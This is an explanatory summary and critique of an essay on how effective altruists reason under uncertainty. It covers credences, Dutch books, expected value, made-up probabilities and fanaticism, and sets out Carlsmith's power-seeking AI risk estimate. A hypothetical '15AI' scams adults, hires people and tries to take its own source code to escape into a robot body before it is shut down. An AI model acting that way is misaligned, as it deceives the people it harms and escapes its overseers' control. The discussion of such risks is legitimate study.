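# Violet Hour's "Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology"

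## The question the essay asks and the theories it starts from

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. It includes researchers, grantmakers and professional organisations that together give away billions of dollars. The movement first focused on global poverty. The charity evaluator GiveWell ranked charities by the good they did per dollar, and those that distributed malaria nets ranked well. Since then, much of the movement has turned to longtermism, the view that altruistic effort should go mainly to improving the very long-run future, thousands of years from now or later.

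"Effective Altruism's Implicit Epistemology" is an essay about how people in the effective altruism movement reason. A member who writes under the name Violet Hour cross-posted it from a blog called The Violet Hour to the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, on 18 October 2022. As of early 2026, it had 129 points from readers' votes and 12 comments, according to the EA Forum's *Community epistemic health* page. Here, "epistemology" means the habits by which a group of people form beliefs and set priorities when they are unsure, rather than its usual meaning, the philosophical study of knowledge.

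Violet Hour calls the piece "mostly a work of sociology rather than philosophy", and writes for readers less involved with EA than the Forum's regulars. The essay aims to describe EA's epistemic habits and does not fully defend them. Violet Hour adds in an appendix that the description is groundwork for a later project to judge whether the habits are any good.

### Mild premises, odd priorities

The puzzle starts from three claims that Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of EA's best-known advocates, gives as the core argument for longtermism:

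1. The people who will live after us count, morally speaking.
2. They may exist in "enormous numbers".
3. What we do now can change how their world turns out.

None of these commitments sounds eccentric, yet the people who accept them have ended up working mainly on the safety of advanced AI, on preventing deliberately engineered pandemics, and on promoting EA itself. Outsiders often find these priorities bizarre. Violet Hour, who has been a member of the community for some time, admits to being puzzled by that reaction. The essay's question is why the priorities look so strange if the stated commitments are so ordinary.

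The essay attributes the strangeness mostly to how EAs reason under uncertainty, and much less to what they value. Four informal norms about putting numbers on speculative questions and when to stop trusting the results explain much of it. The formal theories that EAs cite do not contain these norms.

This is partly right even without the norms. MacAskill's premises are easy to accept partly because they contain no quantities. "Enormous numbers" is vague, whereas the philosophers Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, whom the essay cites, put the expected number of future beings at 10²⁴ or more. If a project lowers the chance of human extinction by one part in 10¹⁸, a change far too small to detect, multiplying the two figures makes the project worth about a million future lives. Someone who accepts the three premises has not agreed to that multiplication, or to the idea that anyone could estimate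 such a small change in the chance of extinction.

Early in the essay, Violet Hour says that "EA" will from then on mean mainly longtermist EA, and hopes this won't annoy too many people. One commenter weakly downvoted the post over this, objecting that many EAs are not longtermists, that it isn't clear even a majority are, and that the shorthand needlessly alienates people. This commenter proposed "LT-EA" instead, and another comment proposed "LEA". The complaint is fair. An essay that attributes habits of reasoning to a group also needs to make clear which group it means, and someone who compares malaria charities using field data may have little need of the more speculative habits. Violet Hour did not reply in the thread, but the follow-up essay of April 2023, *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, uses "longtermist EA (LEA)".

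### Credences and the sure-loss argument

The way EAs talk draws on two formal theories. The first is Subjective Bayesianism, a theory of how an ideally rational agent handles uncertainty. It represents your confidence in any claim as a number between 0 and 1, called your credence. Credences must obey the laws of probability, so your credence that it will rain tomorrow and your credence that it won't must add up to 1.

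They also have to change in a particular way when you learn something, by Bayes' rule:

P(rain | clouds) = P(clouds | rain) × P(rain) / P(clouds)

Say your credence in rain is 0.3, and you think dark morning clouds appear on 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. Your credence that you'll see clouds is then 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.38. If you do see them, your credence in rain should rise to 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63.

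Violet Hour outlines the standard argument that your confidence should obey the laws of probability. If your credences break these laws, someone who knows no more than you do can offer you a set of bets that each look acceptable to you but together are certain to lose you money.

Suppose someone has credence 0.6 that it will rain and credence 0.6 that it won't. They value a bet that pays one dollar if it rains at 60 cents, and a bet that pays one dollar if it doesn't at 60 cents too, so they buy both for $1.20. Exactly one bet pays out, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Credences that add up to less than 1 also guarantee a loss. Someone with credences of 0.4 and 0.4 will sell both bets for 80 cents in total and then owe a dollar.

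Similar arguments support the other laws of probability. *Cooking the Dutch Books*, a blog post on these sets of bets (philosophers call them Dutch books), starts with the rule that no credence may fall below zero. A person with credence −0.1 in some event values a bet that pays a dollar if it happens at minus 10 cents, so they would pay someone 10 cents to accept that bet from them. They lose 10 cents if the event doesn't happen and $1.10 if it does.

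A commenter caught a slip by Violet Hour here. The essay calls this argument a "money pump", says there are proofs, and links to a book on money pumps by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. The commenter reported that the book had plenty about cyclic preferences and decision trees, but that they could find no proof that a person's uncertainty has to take the form of probabilities. They asked for a page number, and no one answered in the thread. The commenter was apparently Noah Scales, though the evidence is circumstantial. The comment mentions a critique in progress about "unweighted beliefs", and Scales has written elsewhere of a critique urging EAs to prefer beliefs to credences.

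The commenter was right about the citation. A money pump in the usual sense exploits preferences. Take someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with C, they will pay a cent to swap it for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C, which leaves them with C again and three cents poorer. They can be certain throughout what A, B and C are, so the example shows nothing about credences. The essay needs the sure-loss argument above, which is a different result and fits the essay's own description of a series of bets with a guaranteed loss. The mistake is in the name and the link, which are easy to correct.

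An argument for credences can also start from preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* explains that the Von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem takes an agent's probabilities as given, while Leonard Savage's theorem constructs them from the agent's preferences. The argument therefore has to assume something like Savage's axioms, because ruling out cyclic preferences isn't enough.

The arithmetic of the sure-loss argument is beyond dispute, but the step from "these bets would lose you money" to "you are irrational" needs two further assumptions. The first is that a credence of 0.6 commits you to paying 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar, and the second is that if you'd accept each bet alone, you'd accept them together. A real person who noticed that they were about to pay $1.20 for a certain dollar would just stop. *Cooking the Dutch Books* is explicit that the bettor is an idealisation.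 Violet Hour concedes in a footnote that philosophers dispute the argument's force, and says the purpose is only to set out what EA researchers tend to endorse.

Even if the sure-loss argument succeeds, it constrains credences very little. Someone with credence 0.99 that aliens will invade next week, and 0.01 that they won't, is safe from any Dutch book. One commenter suspected that EAs are closer to *objective* Bayesianism, the view that your evidence also limits which credences are reasonable for you. That seems plausible, since EAs who argue over a probability think some answers are better than others. If so, the sure-loss argument can't support the particular numbers they arrive at.

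The commenter who checked the book had met money pumps on the Forum before, in an argument about population ethics. According to that argument, if you want to make existing people happy but are indifferent to creating new happy people, a trader can exploit your preferences to take your money, so you ought to care about both. The commenter doubted that the analogy holds for ethical views, and that one should revise an ethical view even if it does. The distinction between making existing people happy and creating new ones is also a problem for the essay's puzzle. Violet Hour takes EA's values to be mostly ordinary, because few people are relaxed about future suffering or human extinction, especially an extinction that might come in their own lifetimes. But a person can dread extinction because of everyone it would kill, and put no value on the 10²⁴ people who would otherwise have lived. If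 many outsiders think that way, some of the disagreement about priorities is about values.

### Expected value

Credences alone don't determine which action to take, so EAs look to expected value theory. Under this theory, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and chooses the action with the highest total.

Violet Hour borrows an example from 80,000 Hours, an organisation in the movement that gives career advice. In front of you is what looks like a glass of beer, from a factory that also makes a poison of the same colour. One glass in every hundred is poison. Should you drink it? You'd probably enjoy it, but the rare bad outcome is so much worse than the common good one that you should leave it alone. The essay puts the expected value of drinking at −995.05, against zero for not drinking. Values of +5 for a beer and −100,000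 for poison, which are a reconstruction from that total, give the same figure:

| Outcome | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 0.99 | +5 | +4.95 |
| Poison | 0.01 | −100,000 | −1,000 |
| Total | | | −995.05 |

Nearly the whole total comes from the unlikely row. With these values, the drink is worth having only if fewer than about one glass in 20,000 is poison. For the same reason, a small chance of a vast catastrophe can outweigh a near-certain but modest benefit, and the exact size of a small probability can matter so much.

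In practice hardly anyone in EA runs this calculation over the next million years. 80,000 Hours and Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, rely on proxies: how important a problem is, how neglected, and how tractable. 80,000 Hours warns against taking even those estimates literally. Violet Hour can't recall meeting anyone at a big EA organisation who took the output of a single quantitative model at face value, and says that decisions depend heavily on intuition and informal judgement. That is one insider's experience, but it counts against critics who think people in EA simply do whatever their calculations recommend.

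### What the theories leave open

Violet Hour compares EAs to painters. Picasso saw something appealing in surrealism and drew on it in his later work without adopting it as a set of rules. Violet Hour thinks EAs treat Subjective Bayesianism and expected value theory similarly, as an attractive picture of ideal reasoning that they approximate in partial and idiosyncratic ways. The comparison rests on the claim that, for creatures like us, these frameworks "radically underdetermine" which procedures to follow.

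This seems correct. Suppose you fully accept both theories, and someone at a party asks you for the probability of an alien invasion in the next two weeks. An ideal agent already has a credence about this and can consult it without effort. You have no such credence to consult, and no theorem about ideal agents settles whether you should work out a number, or whether one you reached after a minute's thought should influence what you do next.

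So neither side can win on philosophy alone. Neither a proof that rational credences obey the probability laws nor a refutation of that proof would settle whether the EA habit of stating credences is useful. Evidence about people would help, and the essay has a little. In psychological experiments people often reason badly with probabilities, but Philip Tetlock's research on forecasters suggests that prompting them to think in explicit probabilities improves their calibration, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen closer to 70% of the time. Tetlock's finding supports the habit, at least for questions where someone can eventually check the answer.

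In the appendix, Violet Hour considers whether the trouble is just that single probabilities are too precise, and thinks that replacing them with ranges would change little. Some philosophers favor ranges, say from 0.1 to 0.4, because they think vague evidence warrants a vague attitude. Someone who adopts ranges still has to decide when to use a range, a single number, or neither, and the answer depends partly on where human estimates are reliable, which is an empirical question.

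*Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* has a good example of when to do without both probabilities and expected value. Someone who sits down to play poker knowing nothing about the game should probably learn how it works before assigning probabilities and picking the bet with the highest expected value. Otherwise they won't know what to assign probabilities to.

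## Putting numbers on speculative questions: the first three norms

Most people could put a number on the chance of an alien invasion if pressed, but they'd think it too arbitrary to mean anything. Violet Hour thinks people in EA are much more willing to give a number, and attributes this to a norm: "If it's worth doing, it's worth doing with made up numbers."

Policymakers, academics and laypeople all use probabilities sometimes, but EAs use them for more things. If you want to convince an EA that housing policy or the socialist revolution deserves attention, they will probably ask how likely you think each claim in your argument is. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, put the chance of smarter-than-human machines by 2040 at about 50%. You can follow the norm without taking such figures literally, as long as you think that producing them helps you find out what's important.

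### Carlsmith's six steps

Violet Hour's main example comes from another Open Philanthropy researcher. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems we've lost control over will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He uses the term, roughly, for an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. They also make and carry out plans, using a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people would let them do.

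He split the story into six steps and gave each a credence, assuming the earlier steps come true. The last column shows the running product of these credences.

| Step | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
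| Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's estimate therefore came to about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note that it had risen above 10%, but he gave no new figures for the six steps.

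None of the six numbers comes from a dataset. Carlsmith admits that he hasn't thought very much about the 95%. When he tried low and high values for every step, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He still prefers a number to a phrase like "significant risk", because it communicates his view better and makes disagreement more productive. If you think the 40% for the third row should be 80%, you get a total of 10%, and you know which part of the report you disagree with. The May 2022 note doesn't have this advantage, because readers can't tell which step he changed his mind about.

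Each extra step also tends to bias the total downward, because people hesitate to call anything nearly certain. Someone who never goes above 90% will give a story with ten steps at most a 35% chance, however solid the steps are. Carlsmith checked for this with a three-step version (65%, 35% and 20%), which also comes to about 5%. He concedes that this isn't much of a check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of the longer version.

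Violet Hour tried the same exercise in 2023, with three claims about what happens if transformative AI arrives:

- People will build superhuman AI systems that pursue goals (98%).
- Those systems' values would mean human extinction if realised (7%).
- The systems would be able to realise them (83%).

The product is about 6%. Violet Hour warned readers not to take the probabilities seriously and doubted that probabilities are the best way to settle disputes like this one.

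Violet Hour's 6% doesn't confirm Carlsmith's 5%, because Violet Hour takes the arrival of the technology as given. If you do the same with Carlsmith's figures by removing the 65%, you get about 8%. Violet Hour's estimate also depends almost entirely on the 7%, since raising it to 50% would raise the total to about 41%. Violet Hour thinks people disagree about the claim given 7% because they disagree about which outcomes to consider.

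### Critics of made-up numbers

Nathan Robinson, editor of the magazine *Current Affairs*, objects that the case for AI risk relies on "made-up meaningless probabilities". Computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks that for some claims about the far future we can make only rough judgements, such as "extremely likely", "possible" or "can't be ruled out". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) tells the scientists who write its reports to use probabilities only when "a sufficient level of evidence and degree of agreement exist". Violet Hour thinks all three share the implicit view that you should give an explicit probability only if your evidence is fairly robust.

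The complaint predates the essay. *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes a critic who says the probabilities in arguments about extinction are "literally just made up". The critic's example is a $1,000 donation to an AI safety organisation, which might cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one minuscule amount or another. The blog post *Probabilities Without Measurements* attributes the problem to Bayesianism itself, because a Bayesian without a dataset can always use "beliefs" instead.

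Calling Carlsmith's figures "meaningless" goes too far, because someone who thinks the risk is 5% has reason to act differently from someone who thinks it's 90%, and each can give arguments for their estimate. The 2015 critic has a stronger case, because nobody can tell a tiny reduction in risk from one a thousand times smaller, and the value of the donation depends on the size of the reduction.

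Barak's position is harder to answer. If your estimate moves between 1% and 10% with your mood, you may only be able to give a rough category. But "can't be ruled out" covers both one in ten and one in a billion, and a grantmaker comparing two causes needs to know which it is and, unlike the IPCC, can't leave the question open. Still, the IPCC's rule has an advantage over the EA habit, because readers know that a percentage in an IPCC report has solid evidence behind it.

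The philosopher David Thorstad makes a narrower complaint in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). One of his targets is the "time of perils" hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will soon fall dramatically and stay low for perhaps a million years or more. If that's true, preventing extinction this century is much more valuable, because humanity would then probably survive for a very long time. Thorstad thinks the hypothesis is implausible and lacks good evidence. Some longtermists respond that a nontrivial probability, say 1%, is enough, since 1% of an astronomical value is still astronomical. Thorstad calls this the "nontrivial probability gambit".

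He compares it with a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future has to listen to endless Christmas carols. He is comfortable putting the probability of that below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless incompatible stories about the far future, and at most a hundred of them can have a probability of 1%, so nearly all must have tiny probabilities. Anyone who gives one of them as much as 1% needs to argue for it.

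Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad quotes as an example, replied to Reflective Altruism that he hadn't been arguing for any particular number. He meant that critics can't defeat longtermism just by calling the hypothesis "probably false", and need to show that its probability is negligible. He also thinks that refusing to assign probabilities amounts to giving the possibility zero weight.

Chappell is right about "probably false", and Thorstad is right that 1% is a substantive claim, even though it sounds like a cautious minimum. Chappell's point about zero weight is only partly right, since many people wear a bicycle helmet without estimating their chance of a crash. But a funder who gives a cause nothing because its odds seem unquantifiable acts as they would if the odds were zero. Thorstad is willing to quantify, and uses made-up numbers himself, but he wants people to argue for theirs.

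### Speculation, and whether the numbers are any good

EAs use made-up numbers for more than questions like traffic and tax rates, and Violet Hour attributes this to a separate norm: "Speculative reasoning is worth doing." A claim is speculative if assessing it takes a lot of theoretical reasoning beyond what we can directly observe. You can guess how many shops there are on a random main street in Minnesota based on other small towns. To guess how many aliens there are in our galaxy, you need a theory of how many hard steps the evolution of life involved. The probability that we live in a simulation is more speculative still, because it depends partly on whether post-human creatures would want to simulate their ancestors.

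Violet Hour compares EAs with policymakers, activists and other socially conscious people who know about as much science, and thinks these people tend to drop speculative topics early because those topics sound like science fiction. Many philosophers do work on the simulation argument, but they don't usually redirect research budgets because of it. EAs are unusual because they will take up a strange question, put a number on it, and let the number affect where money goes.

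Violet Hour thinks that justifying this takes a third norm, the assumption that our explicit credences are "approximately accurate enough, most of the time, even in crazy domains" to be worth treating as "a salient input into action". Unlike a taste for numbers or for strange questions, this assumption can be false. It's true only if people who state their credences do better than they would by some other method. Hardly anyone doubts this for weather forecasts, but EAs believe it about a much wider range of questions than most people do, and Violet Hour isn't sure what justifies them.

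A Tumblr user called Jadagul gives a reason for doubt. If you made Jadagul put a probability on California still being a US state in 2100, the answer would be something like "almost definitely", so maybe 98%. If you asked whether the US will still exist in 2100, Jadagul would probably say 98% again. But California can't be a US state unless there's a US, so:

P(US exists) = P(California is a US state) + P(US exists without California)

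0.98 = 0.98 + 0

The two answers imply no chance of a US without California, which is unlikely but clearly possible. They fail to describe what the person believes, but the sure-loss argument wouldn't reveal this mistake because the answers don't break any law of probability.

You can fix this by lowering California to 97%, but only once you've noticed the connection. Jadagul argues that you'll keep making errors like this if you don't have a good sense of the list of possibilities. Violet Hour goes further, arguing that we implicitly know an arbitrarily large number of these logical connections, can only bring a few to mind, and might change our numbers radically if we saw the rest. Explicit credences on many of EA's long-term questions might therefore be no better than random guesses.

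The California example doesn't show anything that drastic, since hardly any decision about California depends on whether the figure is 98% or 97%. The mistake matters much more to someone who cares about the gap between the two numbers. For someone planning for a US without California, the probability of that outcome has gone from zero to 1%, and if they think it would be a disaster, their whole plan depends on that one percentage point. Longtermist arguments often rely on small probabilities of this sort, so Jadagul's objection is a bigger problem for them than for everyday estimates.

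Arden, a commenter on the essay, replied with the good point that we have to set priorities anyway, and will use some fuzzy version of expected value reasoning whether or not we write the numbers down. The people in Jadagul's story would have similar, and similarly inconsistent, beliefs even without the numbers. Stating a probability puts "rational pressure" on a belief. Jadagul's own example supports this, because you notice the problem when you say 98% twice but not when you say "almost definitely" twice. Arden also thinks that some people ignore AI risk because a catastrophe seems very unlikely to them, and that asking *how* unlikely would help them.

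### Learning the rules first

Violet Hour answered Arden in a follow-up essay, *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, with an example about poker. An experienced player can gain a lot by working out the probability that an opponent holds a certain hand, because they know what's in the deck and how people tend to behave when they have good cards. A newcomer who has never heard of a card game would do better to ask what the cards are for.

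In Violet Hour's terms, the newcomer needs a better state space, which is the set of possibilities over which a person spreads their credences. An ideal Bayesian starts with a complete one. The rest of us have to divide limited time between improving our list of possibilities and refining the probabilities we assign to them. Arden's defence works if longtermists already have roughly the right considerations in view. It gives someone who thinks longtermists are asking the wrong questions no reason to start assigning probabilities.

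Violet Hour thinks this happened with Carlsmith's report. Some of its reviewers objected to how he had framed the steps, or thought the default story behind them was wrong or not obviously meaningful. Framing can make a huge difference. In Carlsmith's version, six things all have to go wrong. Violet Hour has also restated a review by Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, so that any one of three things is enough for humanity to be dead by 2070:

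1. We have less than 20 years to prepare for human-level AI.
2. The technical problem of making it safe isn't "pretty easy".
3. The research culture isn't competent about safety.

Suppose you think each of these three conditions is 50% likely and independent of the others. The chance of disaster is 87.5% if any one of them is enough to cause it, but only 12.5% if all three are needed. People could therefore agree on every 50% estimate and still disagree this much about the chance of disaster. Violet Hour adds that the "any one is enough" version needs its own argument. For example, you'd have to show that a short deadline probably dooms us even if the technical problem is pretty easy and the researchers are competent.

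The state-space condition seems right to me as a condition on trusting the output, but it doesn't fully answer Arden.

The newcomer at the poker table can ask someone who knows the rules, but nobody knows how the next few centuries will work, and grantmakers have to decide what to fund before anyone finds out. It also helped that Carlsmith wrote down his steps, because this gave his reviewers a framing to object to. That supports writing out the steps, but less clearly supports using percentages.

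### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Another defence of explicit credences is that an ideal reasoner has them, and we should get as close to the ideal as we can. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* includes a dialogue by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that challenges this argument. Alice wants to be more like an ideal Bayesian, so she asks Bob if she should consider every far-fetched hypothesis she can think of. Bob tells her not to waste her limited time. She asks if each of her hypotheses should at least describe the entire universe, as an ideal Bayesian's would. Bob says that's far too hard for a human. He keeps relying on common sense, which the ideal doesn't supply, to decide which parts of the ideal to copy.

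Violet Hour supports the point with the theory of second best from economics. If you can't meet one of the conditions for an ideal outcome, meeting more of the others can make things worse. For example, breaking up a monopoly that pollutes makes the market more competitive, as the ideal requires, but it may also increase output and therefore pollution. Similarly, we can't list every possibility, as an ideal reasoner can, so copying their precise credences might not help.

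This only removes a presumption in favour of explicit credences. It doesn't show that they do harm, and Tetlock's evidence that they improve calibration still applies to the kinds of question he studied.

Violet Hour thinks numerical probabilities do some harm within longtermist EA, and explains how using the philosopher Thi Nguyen's idea of gamification. Games are satisfying partly because, for a while, you know exactly what to care about. Gamification happens when a simple measure replaces what you really value. You might go to the gym to get healthier, track your progress by your body fat percentage, and end up trying to lower it long after that has stopped being good for you. Violet Hour worries that probabilities have gamified EAs' pursuit of understanding, so that people think they're mainly unsure which number to give when they should be wondering whether they've asked the right question.

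Soares gives an example of what can go wrong. Suppose you have 15 bits of evidence that Mars is in the east and 14 bits that it's in the west. Each bit doubles the odds, so if you started at even odds, east comes out twice as likely as west, a credence of about 67%. But evidence favoring each direction by more than 10,000 to 1 should make you suspect that Mars moves.

Violet Hour's real-world example is FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose collapse in November 2022 also ended the Future Fund, a large EA grantmaker. The economist Tyler Cowen commented that hardly anyone associated with the fund had seen this risk to its existence, which made him sceptical of their ability to predict existential risks in general. The blogger Scott Alexander parodied this reasoning as refusing to trust a climatologist who failed to predict a shooting in his own neighbourhood. Violet Hour sides with Cowen,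 because a climatologist uses detailed models of one narrow subject, while longtermists make very general judgements about which risks matter most.

That's a fair answer to the parody, but FTX is weak evidence for gamification. Professional investors with no connection to EA missed the problem too, so it's hard to blame the habit of quoting probabilities. Violet Hour claims only that the explanation is plausible, and advises longtermist EAs to use probabilities less while still wanting the wider world to think *more* in them.

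### Would ranges help?

Violet Hour doubts that replacing single credences with intervals would change much, since people would still have to decide when to rely on the intervals. Violet Hour adds in the appendix that intervals don't explain how EAs came to reason as they do, because the community started with precise credences and then added informal rules about when to stop trusting them.

Intervals do help with Jadagul's problem. If you put California at 95% to 99% and the US at 97% to 99.5%, the chance of a US without California can be anything from zero to 4.5%, so you no longer rule it out by accident.

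Using an interval instead of a single probability can also change what you should do. Imagine a grant that uses up 10 units of value and produces 200 units if an AI catastrophe would otherwise happen. Its expected value is 200 times the probability of catastrophe, minus 10. At 10% that comes to +10, so you should make the grant. If you instead treat Carlsmith's spread of 1% to 40% as an interval, the expected value runs from −8 to +70, and you can no longer decide by expected value alone. If you judge each option by its worst case, you'll refuse, because refusing has a value of zero and the grant's expected value could be −8. If you'd rather minimise how much you could regret your choice, you'll make the grant, because refusing could mean missing out on 70 units, while accepting could lose you only 8.

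So Violet Hour is wrong if the claim is that intervals make no practical difference. But the narrower claim, that intervals don't show you when to rely on explicit probabilities, still holds. You'd still have to decide where the interval starts and ends, and which rule to use with it. The newcomer at the poker table is no better off with "10% to 40%" than with "25%", because they still don't know what a card is.

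A commenter on the Forum version of *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* suggested infra-Bayesianism, a theory meant for the newcomer's situation. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator who goes by Diffractor developed the theory, which uses sets of probability distributions to study how an agent can learn when the truth isn't among its initial hypotheses. Violet Hour hadn't read the work and was "pretty skeptical" that it would help with reasoning in practice, but promised to look into it.

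## Holding back from extreme conclusions: the fourth norm

Someone who followed the first three norms wherever they led would reach very strange conclusions. Ajeya Cotra calls this progression "the train to Crazy Town", and people in EA talk about where they get off the Crazy Train. Violet Hour describes a version of it.

Suppose you start out funding malaria nets. Then COVID makes you wonder how bad a deliberately engineered pandemic could be. Evolution has tried only a tiny fraction of the possible DNA sequences, so someone could probably design a far deadlier virus, and you switch to biosecurity. Next you read that the universe may be infinite and contain infinitely many sentient beings. Nearly all of them are too far away for you to affect causally. But some decision theories imply that you can affect them "acausally", roughly because your choice is linked to the choices of distant beings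 who reason as you do. You're no expert, and some experts accept these theories, so you give them some credence. Any chance of doing infinite good has infinite expected value, so you start calculating how best to help these beings. Some time later, while double-checking your calculations, you decide that something is off and go back to biosecurity.

Cotra gives a different account, in which the simulation argument and theories about what you can infer from your own existence contributed to her decision to hold back from extreme conclusions.

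Expected value theory gives no reason to turn back from an extreme conclusion, or to return to biosecurity in particular. Violet Hour thinks EAs who do so are following a fourth norm. If an argument leads to a conclusion that is both speculative and fanatical, they "treat this as a sign that something has gone wrong". Violet Hour uses "fanatical" to mean willing to give a cause all the available resources, whether EA's or the world's, even when success looks unlikely. Suppose the calculations favoured research on breaking out of a computer simulation, however much money it had already received. Violet Hour guesses that many EAs would be glad to see someone working on it, but few would want to spend the whole budget on it.

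Decision theorists use "fanaticism" for something much stronger. They call you fanatical if, for any guaranteed good and any tiny probability, some prize is big enough that you'd give up the guaranteed good for that chance of winning it. Someone who would spend everything on a cause with a 10% chance of success may be fanatical in Violet Hour's sense and still turn down every one-in-a-trillion gamble.

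### Two imagined emergencies

Violet Hour uses two stories to argue that insufficient expected value is not the only reason EAs hold back from going all in.

In 2028 DeepMind releases "15AI", with roughly the abilities of an average 15-year-old. It has internet access but no body, and it knows that its values differ from its developers'. It scams adults into opening bank accounts, hires people to act for it, and tries to get its own source code so it can move to a robot body. DeepMind eventually finds out and shuts it down.

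In the other story, AI progress has stalled, and in 2120 bioterrorists begin releasing engineered viruses. The epidemics are small but kill many people. Investigators go through recent biology PhDs and orders for synthetic genes, and governments tighten screening, but nobody can find the culprits.

Violet Hour suspects that far more EAs would accept committing everything to AI or biosecurity in these worlds than would today. Yet the expected value of the best projects might be no higher. Say the risk of an AI catastrophe is 5% today and the best projects would cut it by a tenth, or half a percentage point. After 15AI the risk might be 50%, but the AI may already have hidden a copy of itself somewhere, so the same projects might cut the risk by only a hundredth, which is again half a percentage point. If people would still be more willing to commit everything, they must be responding to something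 besides expected value. Violet Hour thinks the difference is that people would have seen evidence of the danger, so common sense and speculative reasoning would agree about it.

The argument's weak point is its hunch about what EAs would do. Nobody has asked them, and it's hard to picture an AI running scams while keeping the value of stopping it fixed at today's level.

### Can a Bayesian justify the restraint?

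The commenter utilistrutil thought expected value would explain most of the 15AI case after all. The chance of solving the problem might rise on balance, even allowing for hidden copies. Availability bias, the habit of overrating whatever comes easily to mind, could account for the rest. And if EAs start from common-sense priors (the probabilities they hold before hearing an argument), ordinary Bayesian reasoning will give strange conclusions low probabilities.

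utilistrutil argued that a Bayesian can also justify EAs finishing the calculation and then marking the answer down for being speculative. People have usually spent little time on speculative topics, so there are probably good objections that nobody has found yet. If a clever conspiracy theorist gives you a seemingly watertight case for something crazy, you can reasonably bet that it's wrong before you know why.

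The reasoning may also contain a mistake, and the risk grows with the length of the argument. If each step has an independent 95% chance of being sound, a ten-step argument has about a 60% chance of being sound, and a fifty-step argument has about 8%. The conclusion may depend on one moral theory or decision theory, while a more conventional project looks good under several. If the speculative project still looked better after accounting for these problems, utilistrutil thought it might make sense to wait for more evidence.

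Violet Hour replied that common-sense priors can't hold people back from extreme conclusions when the stakes have no upper limit. In the thought experiment Pascal's Mugging, an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous reward. Suppose the stranger offers to use magic powers to give 10³⁰ people a wonderful day, and you put the chance that this is true at 10⁻²⁰. The expected payoff is ten billion wonderful days in exchange for your wallet. If you lower your probability to 10⁻⁴⁰, the stranger can raise the offer to 10⁵⁰ people, and the expected total is ten billion again. Violet Hour thinks people usually decide that handing over the wallet would be ridiculous, and only then look for a flaw in the calculation.

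Violet Hour asks whether the possibility of hidden mistakes leaves you with some trust in your calculation or none. If you have some, discounting the result may not change the ranking. A project that looks a million times better than malaria nets still looks ten thousand times better if there is only a 1% chance that the reasoning is sound. Waiting for evidence is no reason to hold back if we imagine that we already have all the evidence we'll ever get about religion or infinite ethics, yet Violet Hour still wouldn't expect EAs to put all their money into research on how to achieve salvation. You could cap how much value counts, but then, once the world contains enough suffering to reach the cap, creating any number of further hellscapes makes no difference.

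If you don't trust the calculation, you can ignore it, and Violet Hour agrees that we sometimes should. But then expected value guides you only under certain conditions, and the interesting question is what they are.

utilistrutil agreed that "Bayesianism + EUM, but only when I feel like it" is no real justification (EUM is expected utility maximization). The commenter doubted that the evidence is ever all in, since a miracle or a new idea in ethics could always turn up, and pointed out that research on salvation would itself be a search for evidence. But they granted that there are probably some cases where people hold back and the Bayesian story can't justify it.

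Violet Hour's argument succeeds for the mugger, but not clearly for 15AI. The stakes in 15AI are large but don't grow every time you doubt them, so utilistrutil's explanation of that case still holds. Even with the mugger, a Bayesian could insist that the probability of a promise falls at least as fast as the size of what's promised grows. A one in 10⁵⁰ chance of a wonderful day for 10⁵⁰ people would then be worth no more than one wonderful day for one person. Violet Hour could fairly reply that people adopt such a rule because they've already decided to keep the wallet.

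utilistrutil then raised two doubts about whether this is an EA norm at all. The examples come from Pascal's Mugging, acausal decision theory and infinite ethics, which are niche topics even within EA. And everyone else seems to hold back in the same way. Many people dismiss earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate, because it looks speculative and fanatical to them. The exchange ended there, without an answer from Violet Hour.

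The complaint about niche topics is the weaker of the two, because large EA funders also hold back from extreme conclusions when making ordinary grants. Open Philanthropy practised "worldview diversification", dividing its money among several sets of moral and empirical assumptions instead of giving it all to the one that looked best. This example is imperfect, though, because *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* notes that Open Philanthropy defended the practice partly by arguing that it matches expected value maximisation under certain assumptions.

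The other complaint is mostly right. Violet Hour writes that EA does less hedging of this kind than any other community they know, so EAs start hedging later than other people do. The fourth norm therefore explains why EA's priorities aren't even stranger, but it doesn't help explain why they look strange to begin with.

### Deferring to a better reasoner

In an appendix, Violet Hour considers a justification for this norm that Sebastien Liu proposed. It starts from a view close to objective Bayesianism, on which the evidence itself supports particular credences. We want to maximise expected value using those credences, but our own numbers are noisy guesses at them. Past some point, we might therefore do better by mixing in informal methods, much as an investor who doesn't trust any single forecast buys several kinds of asset.

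Violet Hour likes this idea but finds the argument for it circular. To show that the mixture does better in expectation than our explicit credences, we need a reliable way to judge how accurate those credences are, and we only wanted the mixture because we don't have one.

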